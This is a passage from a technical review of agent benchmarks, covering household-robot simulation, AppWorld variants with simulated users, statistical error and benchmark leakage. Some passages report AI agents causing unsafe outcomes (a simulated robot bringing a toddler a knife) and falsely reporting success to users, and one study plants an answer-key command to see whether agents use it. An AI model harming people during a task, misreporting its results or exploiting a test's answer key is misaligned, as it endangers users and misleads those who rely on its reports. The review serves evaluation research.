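Larchenko and colleagues, whose team won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, labelled the failures of both years' agents on ten activities. The full success rate rose from 20% to 36%. Poor dexterity, usually an inaccurate grasp or placement, was the largest cause of failure, at about 30 episodes in each year. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 episodes to about 7. The robot also fell over less often, probably because the team had limited its torso to positions that human operators used.

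Dexterity may have improved even though the number of dexterity failures held steady. An agent that no longer falls over or skips a step reaches more of the difficult grasps, so it has more chances to fail at them.

For 14 activities that their own model did badly, the team gave control to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before the test, Astra practised each activity in the simulator, where it could save and restore the scene, check which goal conditions it had met, and study human demonstrations. It took notes on what worked. During the test it had only those notes, the conversation from its practice, and the robot's normal sensors. Astra decided where a gripper should go and when to close it, and a controller worked out the joint movements. Controlling the robot this way is harder than choosing a command such as "pick up the apple", but easier than commanding every joint.

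Astra's Q-score on the 14 activities was 0.639, against 0.108 for the team's own model. The gap overstates Astra's general advantage, because the team had tried 27 activities and picked ones where Astra did better or their own model scored close to zero. He and colleagues also cite another Astra system, built by SenseNova, whose result is a fairer indication. It completed 37% of all 100 activities with one arrangement each, not far below the second-place entry's 41.2%.

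Both systems were slow. Astra's episodes in the ninth-place entry took about 17 times as long as real time and cost tens of dollars each. The simulation pauses while the model computes its next action, but a pan on a real stove would keep heating. Astra's main weakness was physical control, especially pouring and precise placement.

### Putting food in a fridge

EB-Habitat and BEHAVIOR both include putting food away, which makes their difference in control easy to see. An EB-Habitat task might be to put an apple in the fridge, and one BEHAVIOR activity is to clear food from a table into the fridge.

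| | EB-Habitat | BEHAVIOR Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent decides | Which of 70 skills to use next | How to move the base, torso, arms and grippers, 30 times a second |
| Reaching the table | The simulator takes the robot there | The agent has to drive there without hitting anything |
| Picking up the food | The simulator moves it into the gripper | The agent has to position the gripper, close it and keep hold |
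| Opening the fridge | The door opens at once | The agent has to pull the door open with a free hand |
| Success | The apple is in the fridge | All the goal conditions hold, with partial credit otherwise |

Ready-made skills can make a bad plan work. EB-Habitat's robot has one arm, but its "open" skill doesn't require an empty gripper, so an agent can open the fridge while holding the apple, as the planner's solution in Language Rearrangement does. Larchenko and colleagues describe a failure in almost the same situation, where a robot arrives at the fridge with both hands full and can't determine how to continue.

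EB-Habitat is harder in one respect, because the agent has to work out what the person wants, perhaps from a description such as "the round red fruit". A BEHAVIOR agent is given the activity in advance, along with 200 demonstrations of it. The two scores mostly measure different abilities, so there is no reason to expect an agent that does well on one task to do well on the other.

### From simulation to a real robot

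Several studies have tested the same robot-control models in simulation and on physical robots. They usually report the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line. The correlation can be 1 even if the scores differ, as when three models score 80%, 60% and 40% in simulation but 40%, 30% and 20% on physical robots.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and those of 752 real episodes for picking up objects. The evidence for opening and closing things was weaker because there were fewer real episodes. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 in cluttered scenes, though the simulation still ranked the five models correctly.

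Precision seems to be a particular problem. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for general handling of objects but 0.84 when precision tasks are included. In one task, a robot has to put down a pair of glasses. If a clumsy attempt folds the legs, the model can't recover from a situation it has never seen.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three models in matched simulated and physical scenes and found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and physical success. It also counted unsafe behaviour, such as knocking over an object while opening a drawer. The simulation showed which model was safer, but not how often it would behave unsafely on the real robot.

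These studies are good evidence that a physical simulation can help researchers choose between models. They are much weaker evidence about Language Rearrangement or EB-Habitat, because they test models that control the robot's movements, mostly in short tasks. They don't measure whether a model that chooses well among instant, faultless skills will also do well with real ones.

A high score with ready-made skills suggests that the agent can often interpret a request and pick sensible steps. But a real robot's skills can fail, and even a perfect plan that needs five skills, each working 90% of the time, would succeed only 59% of the time without retries.

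Retrying is also harder in the physical world. An invalid action in Language Rearrangement changes nothing, but a real robot's failed grasp can tip the object over or push it out of reach. AutoLab and Anyverse Dynamics tested recovery from failures with a real robot making coffee. After failures at two steps involving the paper filter, the robot's ordinary control model recovered in 14% of trials at one step and 8% at the other. Adding a module trained for recovery raised these rates to 94% and 82%.

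A general model can direct a physical robot through ready-made skills. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT Astra to a humanoid robot's skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view. The model receives feedback on whether each skill worked and can change its plan. These demonstrations show that the approach is possible but don't measure its reliability.

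A model that makes good decisions in text may also fail to do so when it has to perceive the scene for itself. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same six everyday situations as written scenarios and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Apple's text-only household agents had little opportunity to misunderstand their surroundings in this way, because they received an accurate sentence naming the objects in front of them.

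## AppWorld extended: new task combinations, simulated users and planted clues

In AppWorld's original tasks, the agent gets a complete request and is scored only on the result. The best systems now solve nearly all of these tasks. Three studies from 2026 kept AppWorld's simulated apps but changed which API calls a task combines, whether the request is complete, or what the agent comes across while it works.

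### Building tasks from sequences of API calls

*A Matter of TASTE* introduces a method, TASTE, that first generates sequences of API calls and then has a language model write a task around each one. Benchmark developers usually start with a request and then work out which API calls would fulfil it, so their tasks tend to repeat the combinations that come to mind. The study applies TASTE mainly to the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench and extends it to AppWorld on a smaller scale.

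Most random sequences of calls make no sense. For example, nobody can change a flight booking after cancelling it. TASTE therefore picks each call in light of the two calls before it. A language model judges whether whole sequences are plausible, and TASTE keeps separate counts for the plausible ones and for the steps that the judge flagged as faulty. Apart from a setting that controls randomness, each possible next call gets the weight

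weight = S⁺ / S⁻

S⁺ is the share of cases in which this call followed the same two calls in plausible sequences, and S⁻ is the same share for the faulty steps. A small constant keeps both above zero. A call with S⁺ = 0.20 and S⁻ = 0.05 has a weight of 4. If the values were swapped, its weight would be 0.25 and TASTE would choose it one sixteenth as often. After 3,000 rounds of generating, judging and updating the counts, 86.7% of the sequences for τ²-Bench's airline tasks were acceptable, compared with 6.7% of random ones.

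TASTE then generates 2,000 different sequences and selects a representative set of, for example, 50. It measures the distance between two sequences as the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one into the other. Adding or removing a call has a weight of 1. Replacing a call has a weight of 0.33 if the new call is similar, such as a search for direct flights instead of flights with one stop, and up to 1 if one call only reads data and the other changes it. TASTE groups nearby sequences and keeps the most central one in each group.

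Finally, a language model writes a request and database records for each sequence, and a program checks that the calls run. Another agent then attempts the task. It is given the correct calls as hints, in shuffled order and with some details blanked out. If this agent succeeds, TASTE accepts the task as solvable.

The researchers tested this last check on existing τ²-Bench tasks that others had already labelled sound or faulty. Of the retail tasks that passed, 97% were sound, but most of the retail tasks were sound already. The published figures imply that the check let through about two of the nine faulty retail tasks and none of the eight faulty airline tasks. More reassuringly, the researchers also read the 15 finished τ²-Bench tasks that no agent had solved and found nothing wrong with them.

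### Does TASTE cover more ground?

*A Matter of TASTE* measures coverage by the average distance between the sequences in a benchmark and by the share of short runs of calls that are distinct. For example, if two tasks each need the calls "log in, search, buy" and a third needs "log in, search, review", they contain six pairs of neighbouring calls, of which three are distinct, so the share is 0.5. The study averages this share over runs of two to six calls.

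For the airline tasks, the average distance rose from 3.8 to 8.4 and the share of distinct runs from 0.37 to 0.78. The rise in distance is weaker evidence of variety, because TASTE's airline sequences average 11.4 calls, compared with 2.8 for the originals, and longer sequences usually take more changes to turn into one another. The rise in distinct runs is better evidence, since longer sequences have more opportunities to repeat a run.

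Starting from a sequence of calls can also produce odd requests. In one retail task, the sequence includes the same call for product categories several times, so the customer claims to have closed the list by accident and asks to see it again. TASTE covers more of the software's capabilities, but the added tasks aren't necessarily ones people would want done.

### New combinations in AppWorld

For AppWorld, the researchers took call sequences from the official solutions to 147 training and development tasks. They generated new sequences from these and had GPT-5.4 write 50 "base" tasks with working solution programs. They then made a harder version of the set. In τ²-Bench, this kind of hardening makes the simulated customer vague, mistaken or pushy, and adds decoys such as a fully booked flight on the right route. AppWorld has no customer, so the added difficulty presumably lies in the request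 and the data.

Each model ran once on each set with AppWorld's standard code-writing agent and a limit of 50 turns. The original tasks are a separate sample from Test-Normal.

| Model | 24 original tasks | 50 base tasks | 50 hardened tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

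New combinations alone didn't make the tasks harder. Three of the four models scored higher on the base tasks than on the originals, and DeepSeek-3.1 doubled its score. TASTE designs its base tasks to be unambiguous, and those for τ²-Bench spell out the request step by step, which may be why even the weakest model did reasonably well on them. Scores fell only after the tasks were hardened, by 24 to 34 points.

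These results therefore give no reason to suspect that agents have merely learned AppWorld's usual combinations of calls. They do make a score of around 80% weaker evidence that a model has mastered the nine apps, because the same models fail nearly half the time on harder requests.

The hardened tasks may be less useful than the original ones for comparing models. *A Matter of TASTE* says that a good benchmark should separate stronger agents from weaker ones. The four models' scores span 46 points on the original tasks but only 10 on the hardened ones, and with 50 tasks and a single run, a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as targets when they hardened the tasks, so the set may be slightly harder for those two models.

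### Requests that need a question

To build AppWorld-UL, in which the agent has to consult a user, Chen and colleagues took 34 scenarios from Test-Challenge and wrote three new versions of each:

- **Ambiguous.** The user wants to email Chad a workout note, but has two of them.
- **Impossible.** The user wants to forward an announcement to an email address that doesn't exist.
- **Needing confirmation.** The user is buying things for a forgetful brother and wants to know if the money he sent doesn't match the total price.

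With three variants of each version, this gives 306 tasks. Another 210 tasks combine two or three of these problems. Chen and colleagues made the changes by hand, at about six hours each. (In an earlier abstract, Chen and colleagues described only the first 306 tasks and a top score of 38.2% for GPT-5, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.)

In the published examples of the third kind, the request includes a condition for when the agent should check with the user. These tasks therefore test whether an agent remembers that condition over many turns, not whether it would stop before a risky purchase without being told to.

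The agent contacts the user through a new command in the supervisor app, and a language model writes the reply. This simulated user has a short list of questions and answers. It decides which question the agent's message matches and gives the answer in its own words. If nothing matches, it tells the agent to decide for itself or to ask more clearly. An answer can also change the task. In one case, the user asks the agent to return everything from the last 32 orders. The agent has to point out that there aren't that many, and the user corrects the number to four.

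An agent passes if the final database is right and it asked every required question. An agent that correctly guesses which note to attach, without asking, therefore fails. This seems fair, since the same guess would be wrong for another user. Chen and colleagues don't penalise extra questions, because some might be reasonable ones that they hadn't thought of. About 40% of the questions that Claude Opus 4.7 asked weren't on the list of required questions.

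The table shows success rates for agents that act by writing code.

| Model | Ambiguous | Impossible | Confirmation | Combined | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.2% | 61.8% | 58.8% | 25.7% | 41.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 20.9% | 38.9% |

Claude's 48.6% is the highest score in the study. Ambiguous requests were the hardest of the three single kinds of problem for all three models, probably because the agent gets no error message when it ignores the ambiguity. Forwarding an email to a non-existent address produces an error message, but attaching the wrong note doesn't.

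Each ambiguous or impossible task has exactly one required question, so failures to ask can be separated from failures after asking. GPT-5.5 asked the question in 80% of the impossible tasks but only 51% of the ambiguous ones. When it asked, it completed about three quarters of the tasks of each kind. Its lower score on ambiguous tasks therefore comes almost entirely from asking less often.

Chen and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.5 knew:

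| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The original AppWorld tasks | 85.3% |
| AppWorld-UL, with all the answers in the prompt | 78.1% |
| AppWorld-UL, with a user who answers questions | 41.8% |
| AppWorld-UL, with a user who refuses to answer | 12.8% |

When the agent has all the information, it scores only about 7 points lower on the new tasks than on the originals. Having to notice that something is missing and ask for it lowers the score by another 36 points. That second drop is slightly overstated, because the 41.8% score excludes correct guesses and the 78.1% score doesn't. Without any answers, GPT-5.5 still completed 24.5% of the ambiguous tasks. If it guessed equally well whenever it failed to ask, counting those guesses would raise its score on ambiguous tasks by about 12 points, to roughly 50%. That is still far below the 83.3% it reached with the answers in the prompt.

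So an ordinary AppWorld score says little about how an agent would handle the incomplete requests that people often make.

Some of the lost points depend on the designers' view of when an assistant should check with the user. In one task, the user wants the agent to apply a new promotional code if it is better than the one in the cart. The two codes give the same discount, so a sensible assistant might keep the old one and place the order. To pass, the agent has to report the tie, and the user then provides a third code. In another task, the user orders kites and sleeping pads for a trip without giving a date, and the agent has to ask when the trip is. Many people would appreciate that question, but others would expect the agent to choose a reasonably fast delivery.

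### Do simulated users behave like people?

AppWorld-UL's scores also depend on a language model that simulates the user. Two studies of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, compared simulated users with people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at once and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A prompt that described these differences and asked for more human behaviour made the simulation less accurate overall.

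Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Lost in Simulation*. They chose 18 retail tasks based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, taking three tasks at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States as the customers, the agent averaged 45.2%, which is fairly close. But it solved 30.8% of the tasks it had never solved in simulation, and only 39.0% of those it had solved 60% of the time.

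Part of this pattern is probably a statistical effect. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time on average has a 33% chance of failing in all five runs. The researchers would then place it at the 0% level, and it would look easier in almost any second test, even with the same simulated customer. Rerunning the 18 tasks with the simulated customer would show how much of the difference comes from the people.

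Other findings from the study don't have this problem. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's score by up to 9 points across all the retail tasks. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a difference that tests with a single simulated customer can't detect.

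AppWorld-UL avoids some of these faults. Its simulated user answers only what the agent asks, so it can't reveal everything in the first message. Chen and colleagues read 312 of its replies and judged four wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 39.2%, 41.8% and 44.5% with three different models playing the user, a smaller spread than Seshadri and colleagues found.

These checks show that the simulated user follows its instructions, but they don't show how well agents would do with people. A person might make the task harder by giving a vague answer or forgetting what they wanted. A person might also guess what the agent needs from a clumsy question, whereas AppWorld-UL's simulated user tells the agent to ask again. The 48.6% could therefore overestimate or underestimate success with real users. The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy, since the fall from 78.1% to 41.8% is too large for a few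 bad replies to explain.

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants called 70.6% of the officially failed episodes successful, and judged a third of the officially successful ones to be failures or only partial successes. Some were probably wrong, because a customer can't see the shop's database and may believe an agent that falsely reports success. But this much disagreement suggests that passing an outcome check is quite different from satisfying a user.

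### An answer in plain sight

Agents in AppWorld-UL often fail to react to something they have seen, such as a second workout note. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by leaving the complete solution where the agent would find it.

In this version of AppWorld, the agent types commands in a terminal and is instructed to begin by printing a help page that lists the available apps. The researchers added a command called "solution" to this page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They ran each of the 57 development tasks ten times and counted how often the agent saw the note and how often it used the command.

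| Model | Saw the note | Used the command | Success without the command available | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| Command A, trained on terminal tasks | 90.8% | 6.3% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Command A, trained on AppWorld | 98.4% | 3.7% | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The first model used the command in about three of 570 attempts. With its reasoning effort set to low, it solved 4% of the tasks and never used the command, although it saw the note in 97% of attempts.

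The models may have suspected a trap or considered the command cheating. But when Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what the agents wrote after seeing the note, it found no case of suspicion. In 78% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts and almost all of GLM-4.7's, the agent never mentioned the command. In one episode, gpt-oss-120b copied out the list of apps, including "solution", then moved straight to the phone app. This evidence isn't conclusive, because models don't write down everything that affects their choices, and training against cheating could make them ignore an answer key without mentioning it.

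A test on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, supports the simpler explanation that the agents weren't paying attention. The solution was a file in the agent's working folder, and gpt-oss-120b opened or ran it in 37% of attempts. When the researchers interrupted the agent as it first saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant, the figure rose to 53%. They didn't repeat this test in AppWorld, where the rate was far lower to begin with. It may be lower because an agent looking for the phone app scans the help page only for that name, whereas opening unfamiliar files is a normal part of terminal work.

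The study tested none of the strongest proprietary models, which may be more attentive. For the models it did test, the results make a good AppWorld score weaker evidence that an agent reads its surroundings carefully and adjusts its plan. The original tasks reward finding information the agent is already looking for, such as a password or the name of an API. An agent can do that well and still overlook a warning or shortcut it didn't expect.

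Training on AppWorld may make this slightly worse. Across all three training runs of each, the Command A model trained on AppWorld's own tasks used the solution command less often than the one trained on a broader set of terminal tasks. On the original tasks, the AppWorld-trained model did better with one attempt (43.8% against 34.7%) but slightly worse with ten (62.0% against 64.3%). Engländer and colleagues take this as a sign that narrow training reduces the range of solutions a model tries, but the difference with ten attempts is only about one task in 57, so it is weak evidence. They also tried three ways of training models to use unexpected information, and none worked.

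## How precise and comparable the scores are

Many of the comparisons so far depend on a few dozen tasks. For example, the AppWorld agent that Apple's researchers trained with SGE scored 66.6% ± 2.9 on the 57 tasks of the easiest tier. The 2.9 is the standard error over three training runs, which estimates how far an average of three runs typically falls from the average of very many. Because all three runs used the same 57 tasks, the 2.9 wouldn't reflect it if those tasks happened to suit the agent and made all three scores too high.

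### Error from having few tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The standard error then measures how much the score would typically change with a different sample. If an agent attempts n independent tasks once each and passes a share p, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 66.6% score on 57 tasks is √(0.666 × 0.334 / 57), or 6.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 54% to 79%.

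The same calculation for the other tests that Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues ran also gives errors well above the published ones:

| Test | Tasks | SGE score | Published error (training runs) | Error from the choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 57 | 66.6% | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Language Rearrangement | 100 | 60.8% | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| AndroidWorld | 30 | 36.7% | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Coding | 228 | 29.2% | 0.7 | 3.0 |

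The last column assumes one attempt per task, so it is somewhat too high. In Language Rearrangement, for example, each trained agent attempted every task eight times. Repeated attempts average out luck within a task, but not the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. In Miller's example, where the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, four attempts per task halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but even unlimited attempts remove only two thirds of it. That reduction would lower the 4.9 for Language Rearrangement to 2.8, still nearly five times the published figure.

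AppWorld's developers wrote its tasks by hand, so the tasks aren't really a random sample. Someone who cares only about these 57 tasks can ignore sampling error, but most readers want to know how the agent would do on similar ones.

### Luck between runs, and at the top of a leaderboard

The same agent's results can vary widely between attempts. On an expense task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Much of this variation averages out over a whole benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. This variation remained even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choices.

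For AppWorld, *Explore More, Drift Less* estimates that this kind of luck adds an error of half a point to a score averaged over four attempts per task, which is probably too low. The paper averages the tasks' standard deviations, but the error depends on the average of their squares. A task with mixed results in four attempts has a standard deviation of at least 0.43, and a task with the same result in all four has a standard deviation of zero. The published average of 0.13 therefore implies that roughly a quarter of the tasks had mixed results. Averaging the squares gives an error of about 1 point for four attempts per task and 2 points for one.

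On Princeton's *AppWorld Normal* page, the "confidence interval" is the range from an agent's lowest-scoring run to its highest. With two runs, that range would contain the agent's long-run average only about half the time.

Luck also inflates the top score on a leaderboard, because an agent is more likely to come first if its run was lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled the tasks of 14 benchmarks and ranked the models again. They estimated that the top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in the record score in 2025 were smaller than that. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 of the benchmark's 173 entries.

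AppWorld wasn't among the 14 benchmarks, but the same kind of luck may have raised CANOPY's leaderboard score. The agent scored 86.9% on Test-Normal in its single leaderboard run, compared with an average of 83.2% over four runs with the same interaction budget. The average is the better estimate of its performance.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A difference between two agents can be more precise than either score. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both scores fall, and much of the effect cancels out in the difference. With r as the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks, the standard error of the difference is

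SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

In AppWorld, SGE scored 66.6% and standard training scored 49.3%, a difference of 17.3 points. The standard errors of the two scores are 6.2 and 6.6 points. The standard error of the difference depends on how correlated the scores are, which the study doesn't report. With no correlation, the standard error would be 9.1 points and the 95% interval would run from just below zero to 35 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 6.4 points and the interval would run from 5 to 30. Some correlation is likely because both agents started from the same model.

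Pairing the results by task doesn't remove the differences between training runs. The published errors from those differences, 2.9 and 5.0, combine to 5.8 points. Adding this to the paired error widens the interval for the AppWorld gain until it nearly reaches zero again, so the gain is suggestive on its own but not conclusive. The Language Rearrangement gain of 14.8 points is better supported, because it is about three times its paired error and the training runs differed very little.

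### Clusters of three tasks

These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but successes in AppWorld cluster by scenario. The published scores limit how strong the clustering can be. For CANOPY's agent, a TGC of 86.9% means that it failed 22 of the 168 tasks, and an SGC of 80.4% means that all 22 were in 11 of the 56 scenarios. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this clustering. It is 0 if tasks in the same scenario succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. For this agent, ρ is lowest, at 0.42, if each of the 11 scenarios had two failures, and highest, at 0.69, if five had three failures, one had two and five had one.

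With m variants per scenario, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here the factor is between 1.85 and 2.37. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor, which raises it from 2.6 points to between 3.5 and 4.0.

The amount of clustering depends on the agent. LOOP's leaderboard scores, a TGC of 72.6% and an SGC of 53.6%, imply a ρ between 0.22 and 0.52. If the SGE agent's ρ were between 0.22 and 0.69, its 57 tasks would provide only as much information as about 24 to 40 independent tasks, and its standard error would be 7.5 to 9.6 points instead of 6.2.

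Other benchmarks have the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports errors 40% to 60% too small.

Miller recommends calculating in advance the smallest difference a test could detect. For two agents that attempt each task once and get different results on 30% of tasks, the table gives the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level.

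| Test tasks | If independent | With a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 (easiest tier of Test-Normal) | 19 points | 25 points |
| 168 (all of Test-Normal) | 12 points | 16 points |
| 585 (both test sets) | 6 points | 9 points |

Running each task several times would lower these figures somewhat. But under these assumptions, even the two test sets combined can't reliably detect a difference of a few points.

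### Choosing tasks that a model failed

A filter that keeps tasks a model failed also keeps some that it failed by chance. If the model solves a task 10% of the time, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing eight attempts in a row, so about 43 out of 100 such tasks would pass the filter. With eight new attempts at each of those 43, the same untrained model would solve about 25 at least once. If a researcher had trained the model in between, these successes would look like learning. A simple check is to give the untrained model the same number of new attempts.

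Stricter filters reduce the problem but don't remove it. Apple's researchers, for example, required 256 failed attempts on each of their 144 coding problems. For a task chosen in advance, that many failures still allow a true success rate of up to about 1.2% at 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.012)²⁵⁶ is about 0.05. At the researchers' usual 1,024 attempts per update, training would give each problem another 256 attempts within about 36 updates, so some first successes could come from trying again. This doesn't undermine the comparison with standard training, which used the same problems and a similar number of attempts.

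Filtering by one model's failures also biases comparisons against that model. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 tasks, with 40 solved by both. If a researcher keeps only the 50 tasks that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 20%, although they did equally well on the full set.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on four sets of language questions. They filtered each set with 18 different models in turn, each time removing the questions that were easy for that model. The models' ranking changed with the filter, and nearly every model fell several places on the questions it had filtered. Stronger filters also kept more questions on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the difficulty may have come from ambiguous questions or wrong answers.

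Using a panel of models spreads the effect across its members. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, simulated panels that kept only the tasks that few of their members solved. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, being in an eight-model panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on average, compared with 0.39 points for a 96-model panel. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, being in an eight-model panel lowered the score by 6.48 points.

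Part of this loss comes from scoring the same answers that the filter used. When Li scored new answers to differently worded prompts, the loss with eight models fell to 1.24 points. Some loss remained because the same tasks tend to be hard for a model each time. When half the panel came from one family, models from that family that weren't on the panel also lost points, 0.66 relative to similar models.

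These effects don't always change rankings. Li compared three published subsets of coding benchmarks with their full versions and found no clear reversals. Only one of the three subsets had been filtered using model results.

Apple's AndroidWorld filter, by contrast, removed some tasks that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had never solved. The remaining tasks probably favour that model and related ones, including the smaller Qwen model that Apple trained. This matters little when comparing training methods on the same model, but it could bias a comparison with another company's model.

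### Faults that count as failures

More tasks and more attempts reduce random error, but they don't correct for a faulty simulator. If 5% of episodes fail because the server crashes, an agent that would otherwise score 80% scores 76%, and one that would score 40% scores 38%, so the gap between them shrinks. SGC falls more, because a crash in any one of three variants fails the whole scenario, and only 86% of scenarios would avoid a crash.

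Crashes can also distort training. If 31 of 32 attempts at a task succeed and a crash ends the other, CANOPY's method would strongly discourage whatever the agent did in that attempt. Its developers therefore exclude an episode when the server appears to be at fault, for example because another episode used up the memory. An infinite loop in the agent's own code still counts as a failure. The server's classification of the cause can be wrong, and the developers didn't record how many episodes they excluded. They also can't say how much this rule contributed to the improvement they saw after repairing their server.

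Errors in the outcome checks can partly cancel out. In the τ²-bench audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, nearly 10% of the verdicts were wrong, but the success rate was only 4.5 points too low because the checker had failed some successful runs and passed some failed ones. The errors won't cancel out equally for every agent, so they can still affect comparisons between agents.

In a small test, one faulty scenario can noticeably lower the highest possible score. If a bug made one of the 19 scenarios in AppWorld's easiest tier impossible, no agent could score above 94.7% on that tier.

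### Leaked test tasks

A model trained on the test tasks can score well through memorization. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested models by giving them one benchmark question and letting them continue writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a problem from HumanEval, an older programming test, then reproduced the next ones in order. Across the study's runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, so leakage can affect one model in a comparison far more than another.

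This is not evidence that AppWorld has leaked. The encrypted runs on its leaderboard contain working code for the test tasks, unlike Stanford AIMS Lab's decrypted records. AppWorld's instructions forbid entrants from posting their runs unencrypted elsewhere, but this rule prevents leaks only if everyone with access complies.

Language Rearrangement is better protected against memorization because its generator can easily produce new episodes. A model that had memorized an old episode would still have to search for the objects in a new one.

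### What a report should state

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish the result for every task by default. If those results included scenario labels, others could calculate the correlations that had to be assumed or bracketed in the AppWorld examples above.

The data also need accurate labels. Stanford AIMS Lab lists an average of 54.5% for "Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct", which matches the score of LOOP's trained agent on all 585 test tasks, while the same model without that training would average about 26%. The page also lists only 521 items, perhaps because it merges variants with identical instructions. Anyone using the data to compute clustered standard errors would have to restore the scenarios first.

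Along with the model, harness and interaction budget, a report should state:

- which test set and difficulty tiers the score covers, with the number of tasks and scenarios
- any filter, including which models' results it used, how many attempts they had and what rule decided which tasks stayed
- the number of training runs and of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or one selected run
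- what each standard error covers, with clustering by scenario and paired differences for comparisons
- how many episodes ended in simulator faults, and how the researchers scored them
- any known exposure of the model to the test tasks.

A precise report of Apple's AppWorld result would include a TGC of 66.6% on the 57 tier 1 tasks (19 scenarios) of Test-Normal, averaged over three training runs with at most 16 turns per episode. The standard error would be 2.9 points from differences between training runs and up to about 10 points from the choice of scenarios.
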